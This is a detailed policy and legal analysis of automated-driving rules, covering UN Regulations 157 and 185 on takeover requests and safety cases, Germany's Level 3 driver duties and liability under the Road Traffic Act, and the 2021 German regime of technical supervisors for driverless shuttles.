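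One proposal goes further than Regulation 157 by having the system reduce its control gradually as the user takes over and allowing it to increase control again if the car becomes unsafe. This would help a driver who grabs the wheel and steers badly. However, the driver and the system could end up steering at the same time, and GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal does not specify who counts as driving in those seconds.

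### When nobody responds

According to AUTOCRYPT, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if the fallback user is unavailable or does not respond. This is the state the car ends up in, whereas Regulation 157's minimum risk manoeuvre is how it gets there. GlobalAutoRegs reports that draft guidance describes a fully stopped car with its parking brake on, and possibly its hazard lights. The car may stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space.

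Under the guidance, how a car stops should depend on the situation and the vehicle. Regulation 157 is much stricter, because it normally limits braking to 4 m/s² and requires hazard lights. But it has no provision for leaving the motorway, which would be far better than stopping in the middle lane if the car can manage it.

The duty to stop may also be less certain than AUTOCRYPT's summary suggests. Canada and its co-sponsors want the text to state that an ADSF-1 must stop if there is too little time for a handover or if the handover cannot be completed. The drafters presumably always intended this, since an unanswered request would otherwise leave nobody responsible for driving, but it is odd that such a basic rule needs clarifying after adoption.

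According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE argued in April that features of both kinds must aim to stop somewhere safe and permitted by traffic rules once they leave the conditions they are built for. Under that requirement, a manufacturer could not justify a poor stop simply by saying that a person was supposed to take over.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with prescribing a single performance figure. The manufacturer starts with a claim, such as "handing over to a distracted user creates no unreasonable risk", and breaks it into smaller ones, for instance that the user notices the warning, that the system detects a user who is not looking, and that the car can stop if nobody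 responds. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence from simulation, test tracks or public roads.

The overall standard is that the system must drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", which is similar to the standard in Britain's 2024 Act. The system must also not create unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*).

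The authority also examines the manufacturer, which needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and monitoring the cars after sale. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) describes these procedures as subject to audit and covering the system's whole life. An auditor might pick one late takeover from the test records and ask who investigated it, what they concluded and whether the software changed. The audit matters because the company produces most of the safety case itself and can make it convincing even if its safety work is careless.

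After sale, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report safety problems. In principle, this could answer questions that simulator studies cannot, such as whether owners start to ignore takeover requests after six months. The European Commission has presented research on indicators that could reveal danger before a crash. In a data set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that indicator would miss a driver who takes the wheel without looking. For handovers, counting how many takeover requests end in an automatic stop would be more useful.

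The reporting rules have the same gap as Regulation 157's data records. A manufacturer must report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but on SAE's reading it need not report a car that reaches one in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In July the drafting group removed the choice of stopping place from the guidance on this point and postponed the question of what to do when that choice contributes to a collision. A car that stops in a fast lane without causing a collision may therefore never appear in the reports on failed stops.

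### An eight-second warning in a traffic jam

Suppose a manufacturer builds a system for traffic queues at up to 30 km/h and wants the car to begin its automatic stop if the driver has not answered a takeover request within eight seconds.

Regulation 157 rules this out. A technical service can trigger a demand on a test track, leave it unanswered and time how long the car waits. Unless there was a severe failure, a car that waits eight seconds instead of the required ten fails, whatever the evidence about drivers.

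Under Regulation 185, the manufacturer could try to justify the eight seconds. Its best argument is that at 30 km/h the car covers only 67 m in that time. Braking at 4 m/s², it would stop about two seconds later, when Regulation 157 would first allow it to begin the manoeuvre. The earlier stop is an advantage if the driver has lost consciousness. The German research also indicated that people take over faster in stop-and-go traffic than in flowing traffic.

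The evidence against the eight-second wait comes from the slower drivers. In a log-normal curve fitted to the times of the Southampton drivers who were reading, about 17% need more than eight seconds and 4% need more than ten. The shorter wait would therefore start roughly 130 more automatic stops per thousand requests. The manufacturer could reasonably reply that these figures exaggerate the problem, because the drivers were travelling at 70 mph and had no reason to hurry, but it would need its own trial to show that.

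The size of that trial matters. If *n* people each take over once and all of them manage it within eight seconds, the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is given by

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With 300 people, *p* is about 1%. To show that fewer than one user in a thousand would be too slow, the manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 people without a single failure. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the European Commission's proposed guidance encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of participant numbers and not to test only on engineers. But the Commission removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the guidance on whether tests of the fallback response are "sufficient". One assessor might therefore accept 60 participants where another asks for 3,000.

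On the published evidence, an assessor should probably refuse the eight seconds. The manufacturer gains little from them, because a car approved under Regulation 157 is already allowed to slow down during the ten seconds if safety requires it. The same method could also lead an assessor to demand 14 seconds for a system that works at 130 km/h. By contrast, Regulation 157 gives manufacturers little reason to exceed its ten-second minimum.

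### Which method works better

Anyone can check whether a car meets a fixed limit. Two laboratories testing the same car should get the same result, and an insurer can compare two models without reading either company's files. But fixed limits are slow to change, as the long work on higher speeds and lane changes showed, and a limit that is easy to measure may still be the wrong one.

A safety case can adapt as the technology changes, but the result depends on who assesses it. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that had no matching requirement. Switzerland had earlier asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities also bind countries that only receive approvals. The United Kingdom replied that they bind only the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs'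 *ADS* (2026). Other countries that apply the regulation then have to accept that approval, so manufacturers have an incentive to apply where the assessment is least demanding.

WP.29 has tried to reduce this risk with the guidance document and a workshop, which first met in October and is meant to make authorities apply the rules uniformly. But WP.29 will not vote on the guidance until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), some weeks after the regulation should take effect.

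Most governments welcomed the approach. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. France called the result a milestone, and OICA, which represents car makers, was also satisfied. In the United States, the association of state vehicle administrators, AAMVA (2026), backed performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. China supported the texts but said its own national regulation would have additional and more detailed provisions. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

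The most detailed criticism came from American industry. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supported adoption but objected that nobody can yet measure the "competent and careful" driver. It also argued that rules about a company's processes set no minimum level of safety and depend on individual judgement, even with an outside reviewer. Yet it found the rules on simulation far too prescriptive, since they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. The Alliance therefore considered some rules too loose and others too strict, but both objections stem from American law, which requires objective safety standards that a manufacturer can check for itself.

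The Alliance is right about the judgement involved, but a fixed minimum would do the least harm in handovers. Sensors and software differ greatly between cars and improve every year, so a fixed detection range soon becomes outdated. The time people need to put down a tablet does not improve in this way, and it is about the same in any car. A minimum in seconds, perhaps varying with speed, could be part of a safety case without holding back the technology. The manufacturer would still have to show that its own users did not need longer.

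### Which countries will apply which rules

Regulation 157 remains in force, and WP.29 is still amending it. Where a country applies both regulations, a company could probably seek approval for a motorway system under either. Regulation 157 would be the more predictable choice for an ordinary lane-keeping system, but a system that also hands over on country roads would need approval under the newer regulation.

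Regulation 157 applies in 57 parties to the 1958 agreement. Regulation 185 will bind every party that has not objected or given notice that it will not apply the regulation from the start, so the list of parties cannot be final until the objection period ends. Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, told Xinhua that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had endorsed the global regulation. However, endorsing a text at WP.29 does not amount to applying it.

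Gardner expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements for approval in Britain, with authorisation under the 2024 Act as an additional step. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026. China has issued a national standard, GB 44721-2026, with safety requirements for Levels 3 and 4.

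The United States is a party to the 1998 agreement. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of a global regulation into national law, but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing. So far, NHTSA is consulting until July 2027 on updating its voluntary guidance. The updated guidance may include a chapter on how automated cars communicate with the people inside.

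## Germany's Level 3 driver: free to look away, bound to return

Sections 1a and 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act (StVG), added in 2017, determine what the person in the driving seat must do when the car signals for a takeover. Section 1a describes the cars and defines who is driving them. Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the road, but requires them to take over again if the system signals for it or if the car has obviously left the conditions the system is meant for.

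The sections no longer refer to "highly or fully automated" driving. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) proposed using "automated" instead, because the old phrase no longer matched international usage. Gesetze im Internet's current text of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which includes amendments up to 12 May 2026, uses the new term, but the driver's duties are the same as in 2017.

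### The reader is still the driver

Under section 1a, anyone who activates the system and uses it to control the car is a driver, even while not steering by hand. The commuter with the novel is therefore legally driving. Rules addressed to drivers, such as the alcohol limit, presumably still apply, as does the driver's liability for damage.

The consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv) opposed this definition in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), while the bill was before parliament. It wanted people to count as drivers again only once they had taken back the steering. It argued that, as automation advanced, the law should treat the manufacturer as the driver, much as it treats a driving instructor as the driver during a lesson.

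The comparison with a driving instructor shows that the legal driver need not be the person at the wheel. But an instructor sits in the car and can intervene, while a manufacturer cannot make a commuter stop reading. The German parliament also needed someone in the car to bear the duty to take over, and in 2017 the Vienna Convention still required every moving vehicle to have a driver. Britain later took a different approach.

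### What "receptive" means

The 2017 bill did not mention a right to look away, which Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband considered the bill's central failing. In a survey it commissioned, about 27% wrongly thought they could already turn away from traffic with the systems then on sale, while 39% expected that they would still have to supervise the car under the new law. The Act as passed allows the driver to turn away from both the traffic and the control of the car, but the driver must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit* (receptive) enough to meet the duties to take over at any time.

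The Act does not list permitted activities. The federation had asked for examples, at least in the explanatory notes, such as allowing email and films but not sleeping or leaving the seat. Most of these follow from the condition that the driver remain able to perceive, which a sleeping driver cannot meet.

Noise-cancelling headphones are a harder case. A driver wearing them would feel the vibration of an escalated transition demand and could respond to it. But the driver must also be receptive enough to take over without a demand, and somebody who cannot hear a siren or another driver's horn may not be. The car would probably not detect this, because its availability monitor checks for signs such as blinking and head movement. A driver can therefore satisfy Regulation 157 and still breach section 1b.

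The federation wanted drivers to be free to use their own devices, not just the car's screen. But German traffic law generally bans drivers from holding a phone, and sections 1a and 1b do not specify whether the right to turn away overrides that ban.

### When the system asks

When the system issues a transition demand, the driver must take over *unverzüglich*. The German federal government explains that this means "without culpable delay" and depends on the individual case. The duty is therefore less strict than "immediately" but sets no fixed time limit, and compliance depends on why the driver took as long as he or she did.

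A driver who finishes a text message and takes over after six seconds is easier to blame than one who puts away a laptop, checks the mirrors and takes over after nine, even though the first driver is faster. A court that rewarded only fast takeovers would encourage drivers to take the wheel before checking their mirrors, as many did in the Braunschweig simulator experiment.

A driver who could safely take over after four seconds, but keeps reading because the car has to keep driving for ten, is delaying culpably. But the start of the minimum risk manoeuvre does not prove that the driver was at fault. The German federal government describes the driver as responsible for a failure to take over, but this can hardly include a driver who has had an unforeseeable heart attack. A driver who fell asleep was probably at fault earlier, for carrying on despite feeling tired and so not staying receptive.

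### When the system does not ask

The second duty applies even without a transition demand. The driver must take over without culpable delay when he or she recognises that the conditions for proper use no longer hold, or when obvious circumstances mean that he or she must recognise this.

What counts as proper use depends largely on the manufacturer's description of the system. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), give the example of improper use in which a driver uses a motorway system on a country road. Some systems have much narrower limits. Mercedes's system may drive at up to 95 km/h only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle. Two drivers in the same snowstorm may have different duties because their cars' manuals differ. Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband objected that the bill did not define proper use and that a manufacturer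 could take back in the small print what it had promised in its advertising. The Act still has the weakness that the manufacturer in effect determines part of the driver's duty.

How can someone who may look away be bound to notice anything? There are two ways to read the duty.

On a broad reading, the duty to notice requires the driver to look up from time to time to check that the conditions still hold. The federation feared this reading, arguing that drivers who constantly had to check could not concentrate on anything else, so the system would be of little use to them. An argument for the broad reading is that the system itself must recognise when a human has to drive, so a duty to notice would add little if drivers could always wait for a takeover request.

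On a narrow reading, the driver has to react only to what would reach a person absorbed in a book, such as a bang, a violent jolt or a passenger shouting. This reading fits the text better, because the Act lets the driver turn away from the traffic and limits the duty to what is "obvious". It also fits the history of the bill. According to the federation, the transport ministry's first draft would have required drivers to notice technical faults and the system's breaches of traffic rules, and to take over in response. The government removed both duties before the bill reached parliament, and parliament then added the right to turn away. The duty still has a purpose on the narrow reading, since it covers cases where the car fails to request a takeover even though anyone aboard could tell that something was wrong.

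Courts have had little opportunity to choose between these readings. In their account of liability, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages cite commentaries and journal articles but no judgment on a Level 3 handover. They follow the legal writers Wern and Lenzen, who expect courts to separate the responsibilities of keeper, driver and manufacturer case by case.

On the narrow reading, four common examples would probably come out as follows:

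| Event | What a driver who is reading notices | Probable duty if the car has not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Burst tyre | A bang, shaking, a pull to one side | Take over as soon as the driver can do so safely |
| Siren | A sound that gets louder | Look up, and take over if the system is not built to make way |
| Heavy snow | Perhaps nothing until the next glance outside | Take over once aware of it, if the manual excludes snow |
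| Warning light | Nothing | None until the driver sees it |

A burst tyre is the clearest case because nobody could miss it. Regulation 157 treats a sudden loss of tyre pressure as a severe failure, so the car should normally react as well, but the driver's duty to take over matters if it does not.

A siren does not in itself end proper use, since section 1a requires the system to be able to obey the traffic rules. Those rules require drivers in a motorway jam to form a corridor for emergency vehicles, and an early system that could not cross a lane marking might need human help to do so. If the manual tells drivers to take over for emergency vehicles, the siren is an obvious circumstance requiring them to do so.

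Snow is a harder case because it builds up silently. If it was already falling heavily when the driver switched on a system whose manual excludes snow, the use was improper from the start. If it begins ten minutes later, a driver who has not looked up has probably done nothing wrong. A driver who has seen the snow and knows that the manual excludes it must take over without waiting for a takeover request. But the federation fairly asked how a driver is supposed to know that he can judge the conditions better than the system. In light snow he often cannot know this, and in those cases the circumstances are not obvious.

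The warning light is the weakest case, because a duty to watch for it would bring back much of what the government removed from the first draft. Once the driver has seen the light, its meaning matters, since low washer fluid does not normally end proper use but a failed sensor may.

### What the manufacturer has to promise

Section 1a requires the car's equipment to be able to do six things:

- control the car after activation, including steering, braking and accelerating
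- obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers
- let the driver override it or switch it off at any time
- recognise when the driver has to take over
- make this known to the driver with a "sufficient time reserve"
- point out any use that contradicts the system description

The manufacturer must make a binding declaration in the system description that the car meets these requirements. The car still needs official approval. It must be registered, and the system must either comply with international rules that apply in Germany, such as Regulation 157, or have an exemption under EU type-approval law. For the exemption, the Act still cites a 2007 directive that the EU has since replaced. Sections 1a and 1b set no penalty for a false declaration. The declaration is probably most useful as evidence for an injured person claiming that the car was defective.

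The list in section 1a does not include an automatic stop. Under that section alone, a car could issue a takeover request in good time and then hand back control even if no one had responded. Regulation 157 requires the car to keep driving and then stop itself if no one responds.

The bill had originally required the warning to come "in good time". Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband complained that this gave neither manufacturers nor drivers any certainty. It proposed that a demand should always count as timely if it came 40 seconds before the driver had to take over, though a shorter time could be enough in individual cases, such as in a car park. The federation called this a minimum, but its wording works more like a safe harbour, since a manufacturer could still give 15 seconds if it could defend that choice.

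The federation thought that drivers needed 40 seconds to get fully back into the driving and the traffic around them, which is close to the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers in the Leeds simulator took to steer steadily again. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1.4 km in 40 seconds. Parliament replaced "in good time" with "sufficient time reserve", which makes it clearer that some time must be left after the warning but still sets no number.

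Regulation 157 later met several of the federation's demands:

| Demand in 2017 | Regulation 157 |
|---|---|
| A stated time for the takeover | At least ten seconds before the automatic stop, except after a severe failure |
| Warnings that escalate through light, sound and touch | Light plus sound or vibration at first, stronger within four seconds |
| A car that detects when proper use has ended | The system must recognise every situation in which it has to hand back control |
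| Rules on when the car may hand over, not left to manufacturers alone | The manufacturer declares the types of situation, and the approval process examines them |
| Examples of what the driver may do | None, because this is a matter for national law |

This was partly deliberate. The German federal government reports that the drafters, led by Japan and Germany, developed the technical requirements with section 1a in mind.

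The difference between the federation's proposed 40 seconds and the ten in Regulation 157 is smaller than it seems. Under the proposal, the driver would have to be in control by the end of the 40 seconds, whereas a car approved under the regulation begins to stop by itself after ten. But drivers still cannot tell from either text how quickly they must respond to avoid blame.

### Who pays for a collision

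The injured person's simplest claim is against the keeper of the car, who is usually its owner. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper liable for injury and damage caused by the operation of the car, even if the keeper is not at fault. The only general exception is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that a fault in the automation does not normally qualify, because it is part of the risk of running the car. The injured person can also claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer, without first finding out whether the error was human or technical.

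The driver is liable under section 18 only if at fault, but the law presumes fault unless the driver proves that he or she took the necessary care. At Level 3, that means showing that the system was on and properly used, that there was no transition demand or the driver responded to it without culpable delay, and that nothing obvious required a takeover. The on-board record can help with the first two points, which is why Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband welcomed it. The last is harder to prove, although weather data or a witness may help. If the evidence remains unclear, the driver is liable.

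The Act also limits how much the injured can recover under these two sections. For ordinary driving, the limit is €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. These limits double if the use of the automated system caused the damage.

The amount victims can recover can therefore depend on when the driver took over. Suppose the commuter's car hits a minibus and the passengers' injuries cost €8 million. If the automated system caused the collision, the €10 million limit covers the whole sum. If the commuter had just taken over and caused it by steering badly, the passengers can recover €5 million under the Road Traffic Act. They have to claim the other €3 million under the general law of negligence, which has no such limit but requires them to prove fault.

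The federation found the higher limits contradictory, since the government expected automation to make roads safer, and noted that aviation law sets no higher limits for aircraft on autopilot. But the limits concern the size of a loss, not how often losses occur, and there is a good reason to raise them. Victims of an ordinary crash can often sue a careless driver for losses above the limits, but there may be no careless human to sue if the system was driving.

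The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages conclude that retaining the keeper's liability protects accident victims without gaps. This is true for people outside the car, up to the liability limits, but less so for the driver. Section 8 prevents people who were working in the operation of the vehicle from claiming under the keeper's strict liability, and this normally includes the driver. A Level 3 driver who was reading at the time of the crash is still legally the driver, and may have to seek compensation from the manufacturer.

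### Claims against the manufacturer

A manufacturer is liable for defects in design, production and instructions, and a failed handover could involve any of these. The monitor's design might cause it to classify a sleeping driver as available, a worker might have fitted the camera badly, or the manual might not mention that the system cannot work reliably in snow.

Software has complicated such claims because lawyers long disagreed on whether it counted as a product under the 1985 EU directive. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, expressly includes it. The directive is also meant to help injured people prove a defect when technical complexity would make this excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. In late May, the German implementing law was still a ministry draft, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen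 Bundestages. The directive covers only products that reach the market after the December deadline, so it will not apply to the Level 3 cars Mercedes and BMW have already sold.

In most cases, the keeper's insurer pays first and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. The research service reports that this often fails because software errors are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the car's data. Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband wanted to avoid this problem by making manufacturers strictly liable under the Road Traffic Act, on the principle that whoever controls a source of danger should answer for it. Parliament did not adopt the proposal. Its solution is better for victims than having to sue a car company, but Parliament could have kept that advantage and also made manufacturers strictly liable. As things stand, keepers may pay through their premiums for errors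 they could neither see nor prevent.

### The evaluation and the 2026 reform

Section 1c required the transport ministry to evaluate the 2017 rules after the end of 2019. There were no approved cars to study, so in 2021 the federal government mainly explained why. The UN rules had been finished only in mid-2020, and no manufacturer had used the alternative route of an EU exemption. The government also suggested that manufacturers needed a lot of time and effort to reach the necessary technical maturity while the requirements were still under discussion. Its summary of the driver's duties repeats the phrase "obvious circumstances" without an example.

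The Federal Motor Transport Authority told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages in April 2026 that it had approved two Level 3 systems. Because both were optional extras, its registration figures do not show how many cars have one, and the Federal Statistical Office has no figures either. Researchers conducting a new evaluation would therefore still be unable to calculate the number of crashes per Level 3 car on the road.

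The 2026 reform did not define "proper use" or give examples of "obvious circumstances". It also did not settle whether sections 1a and 1b can apply to a Level 4 car with someone in the driving seat. The parliamentary research service thought they could in 2018, but in 2026 it described the sections as covering only Level 3. The new word "automated" is meant to distinguish this kind of driving from "autonomous" driving, but the six technical requirements have not changed, and a Level 4 car with a driver could still meet them.

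## Germany's 2021 Act: handing decisions to a technical supervisor

The Act on Autonomous Driving added sections 1d to 1l to Germany's Road Traffic Act in 2021. They cover vehicles that can drive themselves within a limited area, such as a shuttle between a station and a hospital. Nobody aboard has to be ready to take over. If the vehicle cannot continue, it must stop by itself. A person outside the vehicle, called the technical supervisor, then decides what it may do next.

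The details are in an ordinance known as the AFGBV, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). The Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) amended only the ordinance's rules on testing.

### Approving the vehicle and the area

A driverless vehicle needs two approvals before its keeper can register it. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) first grants an operating permit. The tests for this permit must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than vehicles driven by people. This standard is not necessarily stricter than the "competent and careful human driver" in the new UN rules, because the people who drive include tired and drunk drivers.

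The keeper then chooses an operating area, which the authority responsible under state law must approve. On federally managed trunk roads, the federal government's road company decides instead. The authority checks that the vehicle can handle the area's roads and would not significantly increase the usual danger of local traffic. It may ban passengers at first, and it must withdraw the approval if the keeper uses the autonomous function outside the area.

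A driver can use a Level 3 system on any motorway that meets the conditions, but a driverless shuttle has to stop at the edge of its operating area, even if the next street would be just as easy to drive.

### A blocked road, step by step

Suppose a removal van blocks the shuttle's lane, and the only way past is across a solid white line. The Act and the AFGBV lead to the following sequence:

1. The vehicle recognises that it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It stops in the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights. The Act calls this state a minimal risk condition.
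2. The vehicle proposes a manoeuvre, such as passing the van on the left, and sends the supervisor data for judging the situation.
3. The supervisor contacts the passengers without culpable delay and takes any measures needed for traffic safety.
4. The supervisor investigates why the vehicle stopped and whether it had to, and records the result.
5. If the data allow a judgement, the supervisor decides whether to release the manoeuvre. The supervisor can also deactivate the autonomous function, in which case the shuttle stays where it is.
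6. After a release, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself. It chooses its path and speed, and waits if a car is coming the other way.

If the van drives off after a minute, a shuttle without a steering wheel must still wait, because only the supervisor can end its minimal risk condition. If the stationary shuttle endangers traffic, somebody must remove it from the road immediately. The supervisor then uses the stored data to investigate.

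When the vehicle encounters a problem it cannot solve, it may also request a manoeuvre from the supervisor. The vehicle must check this manoeuvre and reject it if it would endanger anyone.

It is less clear whether releasing a manoeuvre makes it lawful to cross the line. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill that became the Act, contained no exemption from traffic rules for released manoeuvres. A cautious supervisor would therefore release only manoeuvres that a human driver could also justify.

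### Why this is not a handover of steering

In this example, the supervisor decides only whether the shuttle may pass the van. The vehicle still performs the whole dynamic driving task. A Level 3 driver, by contrast, has to take over that task in a moving car, often within seconds.

This makes a slow response much less dangerous. If the supervisor takes three minutes to decide, the passengers are delayed by three minutes, though the stationary shuttle may be in other drivers' way. Neither the Act nor the AFGBV's section on supervisors sets a limit in seconds. The Act requires the vehicle to signal the need for a release or a deactivation with a "sufficient time reserve", the phrase that also applies to Level 3 cars. The supervisor must deactivate the function without culpable delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.

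The vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches its limits or a fault impairs the autonomous function, so while moving it does not depend on a quick answer from the technical supervisor. Deactivating the function also brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, so it never leaves a moving vehicle without control. The German government had planned to let only the supervisor deactivate the function, but the Act as passed also lets passengers do so.

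The radio link must be sufficiently stable and protected against unauthorised interference. If it breaks or someone gains unauthorised access, the vehicle must stop by itself. When applying for approval of the area, the keeper must also prove that a supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres there at all times. An underpass without mobile reception could therefore rule out a route that the vehicle could otherwise drive.

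### Who may supervise

The technical supervisor must be a natural person. The German government did not want to give the role to an institution, because an institution's internal organisation might interfere with the supervisor's duties. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously but must be ready to act when the vehicle sends a request.

Under the AFGBV, the supervisor needs:

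- a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
- training by the vehicle's manufacturer
- a driving licence for that class of vehicle
- a record that shows reliability, which more than three penalty points rule out

With the keeper's consent, the supervisor may use assistants who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. They need no engineering degree, but the manufacturer must train them at least once a year and test them on simulated breakdowns. An assistant who releases manoeuvres also needs a driving licence. A former bus driver working under an engineer could therefore decide whether the shuttle may pass the van.

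One supervisor may be responsible for several vehicles, as long as they can still perform the duties for each. The bill set no maximum number. Suppose one person supervises 20 shuttles, each of which needs a three-minute decision every two hours on average. That makes ten decisions an hour, or 30 minutes of work. If the requests come at random, roughly half will arrive while the supervisor is busy with another shuttle. Passengers can tolerate short waits, but if a storm brings down branches across town, most of the fleet could be stopped in the road at once.

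### What the keeper and the manufacturer must do

The supervisor's duties are only a small part of the work. Most of it falls on the keeper:

| | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Keeper | Check the vehicle daily, inspect it fully every 90 days, have an official inspection every six months, appoint and equip the supervisor, store operating data |
| Manufacturer | Declare bindingly that the vehicle meets the Act's requirements, assess its risks, protect it against attacks, prove that the radio link is secure, offer training, report tampering |
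| Supervisor | Assess and release manoeuvres, deactivate the autonomous function when necessary, evaluate the vehicle's status signals, contact the passengers after a stop |

The daily check starts with a test drive, followed by checks of the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and other safety systems. Those responsible must be master mechanics, or engineers or technicians with at least three years' experience in the motor trade. The keeper must also arrange for compliance with traffic rules that a machine cannot follow. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021) gives the example of wearing a seat belt.

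The original bill obliged the keeper to store data such as the vehicle's position and the manoeuvres released, but did not oblige the manufacturer to build a vehicle that could store them. Parliament added that duty in the version it sent to the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber of the state governments.

### If the supervisor is slow or wrong

The keeper's strict liability also applies to driverless vehicles. Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, such as slow shuttles, are normally exempt, but the bill removed this exemption while they are driving autonomously. The doubled liability limits for Level 3 systems also apply to driverless vehicles.

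The supervisor is in a better legal position than a Level 3 driver, whom the law presumes to be at fault. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a supervisor is liable only under general tort law, for a negligent or intentional breach of duty. The injured person normally has to prove that breach.

Suppose the shuttle has been standing behind the removal van for ten minutes when a motorcyclist runs into it. The motorcyclist can claim from the keeper without showing that the supervisor was slow, though careless riding may reduce the claim. If the supervisor ignored the request while making a private phone call, he or she is probably liable as well. If five other shuttles needed help at the same time, the keeper is more at fault, for employing too few people.

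Responsibility for a wrong decision is harder to assign. If the supervisor lets the shuttle pass the van and the shuttle hits an oncoming cyclist, the supervisor may have been careless. But the vehicle still had to avoid collisions during the manoeuvre, so the crash also suggests a defect for which the manufacturer may be liable. The supervisor's mistake is easier to prove if the data already showed the cyclist when the supervisor decided.

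The keeper must take out liability insurance that also covers the supervisor. This protects a salaried employee from financial ruin and gives the injured person somebody who can pay. As at Level 3, fault matters to most victims only if their losses exceed the liability limits.

### Vehicles with a driver's seat

The German federal government included ordinary vehicles with suitable additional equipment in the Act's scope, as well as shuttles without a steering wheel. According to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, the intended uses include automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver gets out.

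The rules that apply therefore depend on the function in use. In a car with both a Level 3 motorway system and a driverless parking function, the person in the driving seat must respond to a transition demand on the motorway. When the car parks itself, it needs an approved area and a technical supervisor instead. When someone drives it manually, the rules for ordinary drivers apply.

EU law keeps these roles apart more strictly. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, as quoted by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, allow a dual-mode vehicle to switch between manual and fully automated driving only at a standstill. A passenger therefore never has to take the wheel of a moving vehicle, which avoids the central problem of Level 3.

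A driver's seat also helps after a breakdown. If a defect has caused the stop, the AFGBV requires manual driving until the defect is repaired. Above walking pace, the vehicle must have a driver's seat. At walking pace, the driver may instead use a remote control from outside, no more than six metres away. A supervisor in a distant control centre can do neither, so somebody has to travel to the vehicle.

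### Too heavy for private owners?

A private owner could hardly meet these requirements alone. To send an empty car to collect a child from school, the owner would need an approved area, a qualified person for the daily check and a supervisor with suitable rooms and computer systems. The owner could pay a company to provide all this, but would still have to make sure the company did the work.

The German government accepted this because it did not expect private citizens to become keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future. It had public transport, deliveries and company shuttles in mind. It estimated that commercial keepers would pay about €10.5 million a year, plus €2 million in initial costs. On that assumption the duties are reasonable, since a bus company already has a depot and mechanics.

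However, companies complain about them too. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a 2024 study by the Fraunhofer institute IAO found that companies considered the qualifications required of supervisors and of the staff who carry out the daily check too high. The supplier Continental called for simpler monitoring duties. The companies have an interest in lower costs, but their objection to the engineering degree is reasonable. A degree may help a supervisor diagnose a fault, but it is of little use for deciding whether a shuttle can pass a van. The AFGBV partly reflects this by allowing experienced assistants to release manoeuvres.

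### The Vienna Convention as a reason for the role

Germany created the technical supervisor partly to make the Act compatible with existing international rules. The federal government stated that this required a responsible person who could deactivate a driverless vehicle or approve its manoeuvres from outside. It relied on 2018 recommendations from the UN road safety forum WP.1, which it read as allowing driverless vehicles under the Vienna Convention if a person inside or outside the vehicle, at any distance, could deactivate it.

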